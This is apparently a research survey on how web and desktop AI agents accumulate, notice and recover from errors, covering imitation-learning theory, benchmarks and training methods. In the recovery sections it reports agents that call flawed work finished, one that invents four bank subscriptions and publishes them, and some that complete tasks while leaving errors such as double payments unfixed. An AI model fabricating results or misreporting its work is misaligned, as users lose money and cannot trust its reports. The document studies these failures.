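Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) collects the expert's advice on the states that the agent itself reaches:

1. Train a policy to copy the expert's demonstrations.
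2. Let this policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier training data, retrain the policy, and repeat from step 2.

If the agent reaches the checkout with two lamps in the basket, for example, the expert's label would be "reduce the quantity to one".

For such a policy, let ε now be the error rate on the states it reaches itself, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately. Over a task of T steps, the policy's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

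To see why, suppose the expert takes over for the last step, then for the last two, and so on until the expert does the whole task. Each change replaces one more of the agent's actions with the expert's. The two actions differ with an average probability of ε, and a difference makes the expected result worse by at most u. There are T changes, so the agent's expected result is worse than the expert's by at most uTε.

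When u is small, the cost grows in proportion to T. For example, an expert can remove a second lamp from the basket in a step or two. But if the agent has paid for a lamp and sent it to the wrong address, even an expert may be unable to fix the mistake. In the worst case, u is about as large as T, and the bound is no better than εT².

DAgger also needs an expert who can label states throughout training, and a policy that can learn to act well in all of them. If the agent's mistakes lead to many different pages, ε may be higher than it was on the expert's trajectories. The proof also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for large neural networks, so the theory can guide work on language models but doesn't guarantee the results.

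### What a chance of recovery is worth

A small model shows how much recovery matters. At each step, an agent that is on course goes off course with probability ε, and an agent that is off course returns with probability r. The probability that it is on course after t steps is

r / (r + ε) + [ε / (r + ε)] (1 − r − ε)ᵗ.

Without recovery (r = 0), this is simply (1 − ε)ᵗ, the chance of having made no error at all. The formula gives these values:

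| Steps | Error rate ε | No recovery | r = 0.05 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 82% | 88% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 36% | 56% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 37% | 83% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.6% | 50% | 91% |

After 20 steps, an agent that errs on 5% of steps but usually recovers at once is more likely to be on course than one that errs on 1% and never recovers (91% against 82%). The gap is far larger at 100 steps, because the probability of being on course keeps falling towards zero without recovery but levels off at r / (r + ε) with it, where ε is the probability of going off course at each step and r is the probability of recovering at each step once off course.

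After a mistake, an agent that gets back on course with probability r at each step spends an average of 1/r steps off course, which is 2 steps at r = 0.5 and 20 at r = 0.05. If the agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while on course, its total time off course over T steps is at most about εT/r. This bound grows in proportion to T, much as in DAgger's guarantee.

The model can overestimate an agent's chance of success. An agent can be on course at step 20 and still fail because its detours used up the steps it needed to finish. Some mistakes, such as placing the wrong order, may be irreversible. The model also treats ε and r as constants, but an agent's third mistake in a row may be harder to undo than its first.

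### When copying does better than the old bound

Behaviour cloning often works better than the εT² bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that under certain conditions it avoids the quadratic growth, even when no expert labels the states the learner itself reaches.

Their argument is about whole trajectories instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the agent's choices differ from the expert's at least once in an order. In all other orders, the agent does exactly what the expert would have done. If ρ is 10%, the agent's success rate can therefore be at most 10 percentage points below the expert's, whether an order takes 10 steps or 100. ρ is the same whichever of the two is in control, because they see the same states until they first disagree. The agent's behaviour on the expert's trajectories is therefore enough to determine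 ρ.

The usual cloning loss also suits this measure. The −log probabilities of the expert's actions in a trajectory add up to the −log probability of the entire sequence, so training directly rewards the model for copying whole trajectories.

Suppose there are n demonstrations and the model could represent |Π| different policies, and let R be the largest possible total reward for a task. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

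8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n.

The number of steps, T, doesn't appear in the formula. If the only reward is 1 for a completed order, longer orders require no more demonstrations than short ones. If every step earns a reward, the total reward R grows with T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T².

As with Ishmam and Marino's bounds, |Π| is so large for a language model that the number itself is uninformative. The useful part is how the bound depends on length, and that rests on three conditions:

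- **The model uses the same parameters at every step.** Language models do. With a separate policy for each step, log |Π| would grow with T.
- **The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.** People don't. One shopper filters by price and another sorts by delivery date. For experts who vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T² if every step earns a reward, and in the worst case querying the expert during training doesn't help.
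- **The model is able to represent the expert's policy.** A text-only agent can't fully copy a person who chooses lamps by looking at the photographs.

If even the best available policy errs on some share of steps, errors can again grow at the older worst-case rate, depending on how one measures the misfit. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that such a learner has to interact with its environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious.

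Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider. In both, cloned policies fell no further behind the expert as episodes got longer. They did fall further behind as sequences got longer when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex policy. Each learner had the same type of network as its expert, so the third condition held by design.

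The researchers also give a two-step example in which expert labels help for a reason unrelated to length. The expert's first action is very hard to copy, but a wrong first action is easy to correct at the second step. A web agent might likewise struggle to guess a person's exact search terms but easily learn to refine a search that returned the wrong products.

For web agents, the largest limitation of this result is that it compares the agent and the expert in the same environment. If the shop has redesigned its checkout since the recordings were made, a small ρ on the old site guarantees nothing about the new one. The theory therefore applies mainly to policy-induced shift on familiar sites, and much less to what happens when an unfamiliar page causes the first mistake.

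### Mistakes that stay in the context

The classical theory attributes later errors to the state a mistake leaves the agent in. A language model also has a record of the mistake in its context, which can lower its accuracy even when the next step is no harder than the last.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this effect with a simple exercise. They gave each of seven models a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

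The model's accuracy on individual turns also fell as the exercise went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the drop was not just earlier errors carrying over.

To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues rewrote a model's past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which shows the effect of length alone. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

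Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no better at handling mistakes in their history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but still got worse when it contained more mistakes.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not make more mistakes after earlier ones. The accuracy of Qwen3's "thinking" models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest that the models worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was missing from the history. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

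Many current web agents use reasoning models, so they may be less prone to self-conditioning than the ordinary models in this study. But web agents often keep their earlier plans and conclusions in the history, and a wrong conclusion about a page can do more harm than a wrong sum. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to open one person's profile on a slow site. The agent assumes the new page has loaded while the old one is still showing, and acts on the wrong person's profile. Once the history contains "I am on the right profile", the agent may rely on it in later steps without checking the page again.

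In another example, an agent finds the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, but decides to visit the video games section before reporting it. It keeps leaving the orders page this way until it reaches the 60-step limit. The researchers partly wrote these examples themselves to illustrate types of failure, so they don't show how common such failures are.

Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that about 33% of failures on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, resembled self-conditioning, as did 48% on the household game ALFWorld and 20% on the general assistant test GAIA. One WebShop agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

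Those estimates are weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiment, because repetition can have another cause. If a click has no effect, the agent sees the same page again. A policy that looked only at the page, and not at past errors, would be just as likely to choose the same click as before. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to keep the page the same and change only the history, as Sinha and colleagues did with the sums.

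It is also unclear how much history a web agent should keep. In the arithmetic exercise, showing the Gemma3 12B model only the most recent turns improved its accuracy, but that exercise requires only the last total. A web agent needs to remember which lamps it has ruled out and which buttons did nothing. In Savadikar and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, agents that deleted error messages from their memory repeated the same mistakes. A short note that a button failed may therefore be more useful than a full record of 10 failed clicks or no record.

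### How success falls as tasks get longer

Under the simple no-recovery model, with accuracy p at every step, success falls as pᵀ, so the longest task that an agent can complete with probability s is about

T = ln s / ln p.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.5% that rises to 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete at the same odds, so a gain that looks trivial on a short test can matter a great deal on a long one. In 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single reply and get the right total at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Web tasks have far fewer steps, but each may require the agent to interpret a new page.

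In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues test this relationship on longer web tasks, which they made by joining tasks from the WebArena benchmark that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run. In one combined task, the agent has to report what customers think of a brush, then the cost of the latest cancelled order and of the latest pending one. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 completed only 24.1% of 767 web runs.

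Success held up or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. On the web, the drop came after only a few added subtasks. Luck and the step limit could both have contributed. GPT-5-mini may have passed some of the original tasks by luck, and three tasks that each work 80% of the time would all succeed only 51% of the time. If the 60-step limit applied at every length, it could also have caused a sudden drop, because an agent that used 15 steps per subtask would have time for four subtasks but not five.

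In the paper's robot tasks, a model directs two simulated arms. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as they got longer. If each increase in length had added one independent subtask as easy as the first, the rates would have been about 86%, 79% and 74%. Earlier failed actions in the model's context can't explain this drop, because the model wrote the whole plan before any action was carried out. Part of the difficulty seems to be fitting the subtasks together. In one example, the plan has an arm reach for a second cube while still holding the first.

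Wang and colleagues also had a language model label the cause of each failure. The model attributed 74.9% of the web failures to planning errors, 11.3% to problems with the environment, and none to an accumulation of past errors. The lack of failures in this last category is only weak evidence against compounding, because the labelling rules favour the immediate cause at the point where a run goes wrong. A bad plan that leads to 20 bad clicks would count as a planning error. The model's labels agreed well with a human expert's (a kappa of 0.84), but the comparison covered only 40 runs.

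*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent a "useful null model" rather than an established law. It cites studies of coding agents in which runs showed signs of strain before they failed and failures clustered at one stage. In Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model also had runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered, and these failures were not clearly linked to how full the model's context was. Chen and colleagues conclude that long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely. Most of this evidence comes from coding and simulated business, so web tasks may behave differently.

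You can't tell from the shape of a success curve which process produced it. Self-conditioning makes success fall faster than pᵀ, while recovery makes it fall more slowly. A mixture of easy and hard tasks also slows the fall. If an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half, and never recovers from an error, it would complete 63% of 10-step tasks. Extrapolating from that figure with a single value of p gives 10% for 50-step tasks, but the agent would complete 31%.

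## Do agents notice that they are off course, and can they get back?

Agents often fix a mistake within a few steps when its effect is visible on the screen, but they miss most mistakes that leave the page looking normal. In the error-growth model, an agent's chance of recovering from a mistake could matter more on a long task than its error rate.

### Where failed attempts leave the successful route

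The shopping tasks with look-alike products, described earlier, come from WebStep, a benchmark that Chung and colleagues built to find where in a task agents fail. It has 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted sites, including a shop, an email service and a housing site. Each site logs what the agent's clicks do, such as opening a certain product or setting a price filter, so researchers can compare two attempts at the same task action by action.

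Six agents attempted the tasks in 2026. Chung and colleagues counted the target as found if the last item the agent opened before trying to finish was the right one. They then measured how often the agent completed the task once it had found the target:

| Model | Completed the task | Found the target | Completed the task after finding the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
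| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |

All six agents failed more often while looking for the target than while acting on it. UI-TARS failed to find the target in about 51% of tasks and failed in roughly another 13% after finding it. For Claude, the figures were 9% and 6%. Look-alike items widened the gap between models. When the number of look-alikes rose from one to three, the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4 found the target fell from 94% to 84%, while Qwen's fell from 78% to 51%.

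To see how a failed attempt went astray, the researchers compared it with a successful attempt at the same task and found the last state that both had visited. What happened next fell into three groups:

- Wrong branch: both attempts continued, but with different actions. The most common wrong turn for every agent was opening an item's page, which made up between 33% and 79% of these cases.
- Premature commit: the failed attempt took the final action while the successful one kept checking. The steps it skipped were mostly opening items and moving between pages. The three smallest models skipped a search in 10–16% of these cases, compared with 1–3% for Claude and GPT-5.4.
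- Delayed commit: the successful attempt finished, but the failed one carried on. GPT-5.4 spent most of its extra actions opening more items (64%) or searching (32%), while Fara and GUI-Owl spent 48% of theirs moving between pages.

On one task, UI-TARS committed prematurely when asked to find a dress with a two-year warranty. It opened a plausible dress, wrote that it had the warranty, and put it in the basket without scrolling down to check. On another task, the same model opened all three camping products in the results and compared their weights before choosing.

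The last state shared by a successful and a failed attempt doesn't always mark the mistake, because the two can split onto different valid routes and the failed one may go wrong only later. WebStep's sites also behave the same way every time, so the test doesn't cover slow loading or personalised content.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

A shop accepts the wrong dress without complaint, so nothing on the page tells the agent to go back. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, tested what agents do after mistakes of their own. They used a simulated desktop with office programs and 17 web apps, including a bank, a shop and an airline, which run on the same machine and open in Firefox. Their test, OS-RecoveryEval, works as follows:

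1. Six agents attempt 184 tasks three times each. If all three attempts at a task fail, the researchers keep the one with the highest partial score. This produced 619 failures.
2. People mark the root cause of each failure, which is the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. They also repair any unrelated earlier mistakes.
3. Software replays the attempt up to the root cause, or to 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after it. This produced 2,250 starting points.
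4. The agent that made the mistake takes over from each starting point three separate times. It gets no hint the first time. In another run it learns that an earlier step contains an error, and in another it also learns the step, the application and the type of error.

A run counts as a recovery only if it meets every requirement of the task. The hints help separate noticing an error from locating and repairing it. An agent that recovers once it is told that an error exists had trouble noticing it, and one that must also be told where the error is had trouble locating it. An agent that still fails with both hints may be unable to repair the damage or to do the task at all.

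A language model also read the agents' written reasoning in the runs without hints to judge whether they noticed that something had gone wrong. Its judgments matched people's 92% of the time in a sample of 245 runs.

| Model | Noticed without a hint | Recovered without a hint | Recovered when told of an error | Recovered when told its location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.7% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
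| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.1% | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.9% | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 28.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 20.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

GPT-5.5 recovered from 4 more of its 69 starting points when it was told that an error existed, and from another 10 when it was also told where the error was. Even with the error's location, the two strongest models failed in nearly 60% of runs.

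The errors were hard to notice because few of them were wrong clicks or typing mistakes, which caused only 19% of the failures. The rest came from misreading the screen, planning badly, or stopping too early or too late. Half of the mistakes stayed hidden for 17 steps or more, and 60% surfaced only at the last step. By contrast, the error pages that WAREX adds are visible. The hidden mistakes also fit the results of the office test by Artificial Analysis, where agents usually reported flawed work as finished.

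The help agents needed to recover depended on the type of error. When agents took over immediately after the mistake, they recovered without help in 48 cases, 33 of which involved wrong clicks or typing. Telling them that there was an error added 15 recoveries, 13 of them from misreadings. Telling them where the error was added 23 more, including 19 from bad plans, which no agent had recovered from without a hint.

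Agents often corrected the latest result without fixing its cause. One task was to list a user's recurring bank charges. The bank's website showed seven automatic payments, but the agent opened none of them. It made up four subscriptions, saved them in a memo and published them on a networking site. Editing the post would not correct the memo, and the agent could find the real charges only by returning to the bank's website.

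Many errors spread from one application to another. Without a hint, agents returned to the application where the error began in 33% of these runs. That rose to 39% when they were told an error existed and to 93% when they were told where it was. Agents never recovered without going back, but they succeeded in only about a tenth of the runs in which they did go back.

No model recovered from any of the 180 starting points that came 25 steps after the mistake. The agents kept only their latest 20 screenshots, so by then they could no longer see the page where the mistake happened. Hu and colleagues consider this loss a key cause of the failures.

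There is little evidence for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 had only two starting points at that distance, and Opus 4.8 had seven. Opus had recovered from 2 of 11 after 20 steps, and if that rate had held, it would still have failed all seven about a quarter of the time. Of the 180 starting points, 161 came from the three models that rarely recovered at any distance. The researchers used a later starting point only if the error was still hidden by then, so those errors may have been harder to notice from the start.

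The recovery rates in the table probably understate how well agents handle everyday mistakes. The test leaves out mistakes the agent undid by itself and includes only tasks the agent failed three times. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from a clean start, so its recovery rate reflects only the tasks it found hardest.

### Training on repaired mistakes

Agents may recover poorly because they have seen so few recoveries in training. Hu and colleagues tested this with ReRail, a method for producing examples of recovery. They joined short desktop tasks into 477 longer ones in which a later part depends on an earlier result. Six agents attempted the longer tasks, and software found the error in each failed attempt. A model then tried to repair the damage and was given increasingly detailed hints until a program accepted the result. Each training example contained the flawed history and the successful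 repair, but not the hints.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 of these examples. The model had produced 78% of the repairs itself with the hints. Without hints, the trained model noticed errors in 31.9% of runs, up from 19.8%, and recovered in 10.3%, up from 0.4%. It recovered from 16.2% of errors when it took over immediately and 5.0% when it took over after 15 steps, but still from none after 20 or 25. Training therefore helped mainly while the agent could still see the page where the error happened.

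The model's success rate from a clean start also rose, from 9.2% to 24.5% on the desktop tasks and from 24.1% to 34.9% on Odysseys, the benchmark of long tasks on live websites. Training on a similar amount of data from flawless demonstrations raised the desktop score to only 13.8% and left the recovery rate at 0.4%. This supports the view that flawless demonstrations teach an agent little about recovering.

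A higher recovery rate isn't always an improvement. A version trained on less strictly checked tasks recovered more often (13.0%) but completed only 17.2% of tasks from a clean start. The researchers attribute this to the model going back and redoing work indiscriminately. That helps in a test where every history contains an error, but on an ordinary lamp order it wastes steps and may disturb a basket that was already correct.

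### Returning to just before the mistake

An agent that has gone wrong could start again or return to the last good step. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using 83 failed attempts by EvoCUA-32B on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. A language model marked the step where each attempt went wrong. The researchers reset the machine and replayed the recorded actions up to the step before the error, and the agent continued from there. It succeeded more often this way than when it started again, especially when it had only a few tries.

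The likely reason is that a restart makes the agent repeat steps it had already got right, and it could get them wrong this time. Suppose a task has 40 steps, the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and it went wrong at step 30. If it returns to just before that step, it needs 11 correct steps and succeeds 80% of the time (0.98¹¹). If it starts again, it needs 40 and succeeds 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). With five independent tries, the chance of at least one success is nearly 100% for going back and 95% for restarting, so the advantage of going back shrinks.

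In that experiment, the researchers put the agent back on course. To find out whether agents can do this themselves, they built a test called ReTrace:

1. Take a successful attempt and replay its actions three times. Keep it only if every replay succeeds.
2. Choose a step in the middle as the target, and tell the model to go off course from there, usually for one step or five. Keep the result only if the state then fails the task's check.
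3. Let the agent act for a limited number of steps.
4. Replay the rest of the original actions from wherever the agent ended up. The agent has recovered if they complete the task and the screen had returned to almost exactly how it looked at the target step.

The replay can catch differences that a screenshot would miss. For example, a shop's basket page might look right even though the agent has changed the saved delivery address.

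Telling agents to return to the target raised their recovery rate by an average of 17.9 percentage points. Without that instruction, and with at most two steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned in 27.0% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 17.9% and EvoCUA in 0.9%. With up to ten steps, Sonnet's rate fell to 6.4% and GPT-5.4's to 5.2%.

Bang and colleagues conclude that general models can recover but rarely do so unprompted. The comparison supports this only in part, because agents also learned from the instruction that something had gone wrong and where to return. The test also counts only a return to the target state as recovery, so an agent that fixed the mistake and moved on, or finished another way, would be marked as a failure. This may be why recovery rates fell when agents had more steps.

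Using instructed recovery during ordinary tasks made little difference. When another model monitored for errors and triggered a return, Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Changes this small could be due to chance, since each result comes from only two runs. Agents that returned to the wrong state sometimes continued as if it were the right one, including one that kept scrolling through a font menu that was no longer open.

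### How much of this applies to websites?

OS-RecoveryEval and ReTrace both used desktop environments, so their percentages don't estimate performance on live websites. Web tasks make up only 13% of OSWorld and 21% of the Windows benchmark that ReTrace also used. OS-RecoveryEval is closer to ordinary browsing because many of its applications are websites, but these sites run on the test machine and don't change unless the agent changes them.

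Agents probably have as much trouble noticing errors on live sites as on simulated ones. They miss a wrong product or an invented figure because the page looks plausible, which happens just as easily on a live shop. Web agents also drop old pages from their input, so they may no longer see an early error.

Repair rates from OS-RecoveryEval are less likely to carry over to the web. A web agent that has opened the wrong page can often go back or enter an address, which is easier than repairing a damaged spreadsheet. But live sites can log the agent out, sell out of the item it needs or block it. Most of the agents in OS-RecoveryEval could also run commands directly on the computer, which an agent can't do on someone else's website.

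In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined recordings of GPT-5, running in the SeeAct agent program, on live sites from Online-Mind2Web. The agent recovered from 66 of 201 errors (33%), typically within three steps. In one example from the dataset, an agent looking for a flight mistakenly clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's website three steps later.

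In recordings of desktop tasks, three other models recovered from 55% of 1,202 errors. The comparison with the web tasks doesn't show that websites are harder, because the models and software were different and the web recordings lacked screenshots, which left reviewers with less evidence of recovery. Both rates are higher than most of those in OS-RecoveryEval, largely because Duan and colleagues counted every error, including small slips. Newer models may recover more often. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors, compared with 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

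These findings suggest a change to the error-growth model, which gave an agent the same chance of recovering at every step. Under that assumption, it would eventually fix every mistake. In the web recordings, GPT-5 usually fixed an error quickly or not at all. Suppose the agent makes an error with probability ε at each step, never fixes a share *q* of its errors, and fixes the rest at once. Its chance of having no lasting error after *t* steps is then

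(1 − qε)ᵗ.

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (ε = 1%) and fixes a third of its errors, it has a 51% chance of getting through 100 steps without a lasting error, compared with 37% if it fixes none. Fixing a third of errors therefore helps only about as much as making a third fewer. A lasting error doesn't always ruin the task. Across all the recordings, agents completed 21% of the tasks in which they made errors and fixed none.

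### What going back doesn't undo

A browser's back button shows an earlier page, but it doesn't undo changes the site has saved. If an agent buying a lamp has clicked "Add to basket" twice, going back may show the product page again, but both lamps are still in the basket. Some sites update the screen without loading a new page, so the back button can take the agent out of the checkout altogether.

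Going back can also clear a form. The address fields may be empty, or the delivery date may have returned to the default. Empty fields usually cause an error message when the agent submits the form, but a default date doesn't. If the agent assumes its earlier choice is still there, it may order the lamp for Monday, so it has to reread the form every time it goes back.

Before returning to an earlier page, *WebOperator* retraces its steps in a second browser tab and checks the result against a saved record of that page. This protects the page open in the original tab. But both tabs normally use the same account and basket, so repeating an action that changes saved data can still cause harm.

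*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work through graphical interfaces, sorts actions by how fully an agent can reverse them. It treats clearing an unsent draft as reversible. An agent can make up for a mistaken notification by sending a cancellation, but the recipient may already have acted on it. Nobody can restore a deleted account archive or take back a completed financial settlement. An action can also become harder to reverse over time. For example, a user can usually cancel an order for a lamp at first, but once the shop has sent it, they have to return it and may have to pay the postage.

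Some actions can't be undone, so recovery software needs a rule for when to stop backtracking. The system in *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) treats payments, permanent deletions and clicks on buttons such as "Save", "Submit" and "Send" as irreversible. If backtracking would require reversing one of these, the system makes a new plan instead.

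Some errors can't be repaired even if the agent notices them one step later. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied natural errors by agents that use software tools directly instead of a browser. In nine of the 30 attempts they examined step by step, they could identify the exact moment when repair became impossible, and each time it was the mistaken action itself. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the attempt. An agent can avoid immediately irreparable errors only by checking before it acts, which UI-TARS failed to do with the dress.

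Frontier models still struggle with this kind of recovery. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of 12 models, fully recovered from 16% of errors without help and 27% with a description of the error and guidance on repairing it. Some of these errors were impossible to fix. A full recovery meant repairing the error, completing the task and causing no other damage. In the customer-service tasks, the agent also had to tell the user what had happened. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1 Sol told the user in 74% of those runs, and no other model did in more than 6%.

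An agent can also complete a task without fixing an earlier error. Dokme and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on errors in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. In 40 of the 84 runs where the models completed the task, the original error remained, and sometimes the user had paid twice.

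## Which kinds of training prepare an agent for pages it has not seen?

Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026), in *WebGym*, used reinforcement learning on live websites to raise a small model's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 tasks from sites absent from its training. Developers can also choose better demonstrations or collect them from more sites, but this mainly prepares an agent for new or redesigned sites. An agent that learns from its own practice also trains on the pages its mistakes lead to.

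### Choosing better examples

Recorded trajectories contain detours and long runs of nearly identical pages, and a model that copies all of them may learn the habits of a few sites. Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *WEASEL*, keep only some of the steps. Their main source is AgentTrek, a collection of about 52,000 steps that a model produced by following web tutorials. For each trajectory, Weasel works as follows:

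1. It gives each step *t* an importance score Φ(t), which measures how close the page's text is in meaning to the user's goal. The measure is BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations.
2. It gives each pair of steps a diversity score D(i, j). This is 1 minus the BERTScore between the two pages, or between the two responses (reasoning and action), whichever is larger.
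3. It looks for the set J of a fixed size with the highest total Σ Φ(j) + λ Σ D(i, j), where the second sum runs over all pairs in J. The weight λ is 1 in the main experiments.
4. Checking every possible set would take too long, so it starts with the best pair and keeps adding whichever step raises the total most.

If the task is to order a lamp, this might keep the results page, the page with the delivery date and the checkout, and drop several scrolls through the same list. When the researchers chose three steps from each of 1,877 trajectories, the shortcut in the method's last step found the best possible set more than 96% of the time.

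Before the selection, Weasel also prunes each page's accessibility tree to a window around the element the demonstrator used. The full tree can run to 180,000 tokens. This pruning is possible only in training, because the right element isn't known in advance when an agent is in use. For Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it acts, the researchers also had the model rewrite the reasoning in its own style.

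Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues tested three small models on WebArena's 812 tasks and on WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165. None of the models had trained on either:

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | All 52,000 steps | 10,000 random steps, pruned | 10,000 steps chosen by Weasel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebArena-Lite | 5.5% | 10.9% | 9.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebArena | 5.2% | 8.7% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
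| Gemma3-4B, WebArena-Lite | 6.7% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 11.5% |
| Gemma3-4B, WebArena | 2.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, WebArena-Lite | 16.4% | 17.7% | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, WebArena | 18.0% | 18.2% | 17.5% | 19.2% |

Weasel came first in every row with about a fifth of the data, and it cut the training time for Qwen2.5-7B from 136 hours to 12. Its lead in success rate is less certain. It beat training on all the data by 2.4 to 3.6 points on WebArena-Lite, or four to six tasks, but by only about one point on the full benchmark. Most of the 52,000 steps seem to have added training time without making the agent more capable.

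Selecting steps also accounted for only part of Qwen3-8B's gain. On WebArena-Lite, selection alone raised its score from 16.5% to 17.0%, rewritten reasoning alone raised it to 18.2%, and the two together raised it to 21.2%.

Pruning the pages used for training can make an agent perform worse. Qwen3-8B completed 35.2% of the simpler tasks on WorkArena, the business-software benchmark, before any training, but only 15.5% after training on all 52,000 pruned steps. One possible reason is that the right element is usually near the middle of a pruned page, so a model could learn to choose by position.

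Discarding failed demonstrations helps too. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, had Gemini 3 Pro generate and attempt 3,000 tasks on WebArena's six sites, then trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate the attempts. Qwen3.5-9B scored 41.5% on WebArena when trained on only the 2,322 attempts that an automatic judge had passed, and 37.0% when trained on nearly all 3,000.

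No selection method can supply a kind of page that nobody recorded. Weasel also compares steps only within a single trajectory, so it can't favour a rare website over a common one. Because it tends to drop wrong steps, it may also remove some of the few recoveries from mistakes that the recordings contain.

### Covering more of the web

In early efforts to cover more sites, models wrote the tasks as well as attempting them. According to Lù and Reddy, Explorer (2025) has a model explore a site and gradually refine what it is doing into a task description, which produced 94,000 trajectories. AgentTrek (2024) takes its tasks from tutorials, and a second model checks each attempt. InSTA proposed tasks on about 150,000 websites.

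By 2026, coding agents could build the websites too. For *Weblica*, Claude Code generated each site from a skill to practise (such as picking a date), one of 1,160 subjects and one of 961 visual styles. Without assigned subjects and styles, the sites looked much alike. Training on 2,560 of the generated sites, after some copying, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on Online-Mind2Web from 28.6% to 39.2%. However, the training was partly aimed at that benchmark, because the researchers had drawn up the list of skills by watching a model attempt its tasks.

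Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, trained web agents on clones of real sites. A coding agent built a working clone of each site from screenshots, with its own database, at an average cost of $3.60. The researchers left out any site that appeared in their tests. They trained two models on the models' own successful attempts on 97 clones, then tested them on 220 Online-Mind2Web tasks. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 13.2% to 20.5%, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 11.4% to 24.5%.

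Skills learned on generated websites can carry over to other software. In *InfiniteWeb* (2026), training on 600 tasks from generated sites raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 23.0% to 28.7% on Online-Mind2Web and from 24.5% to 31.4% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. *MintAct* (September 2026) extends Weblica's approach to complete desktop and phone interfaces.

### More websites, or just more examples?

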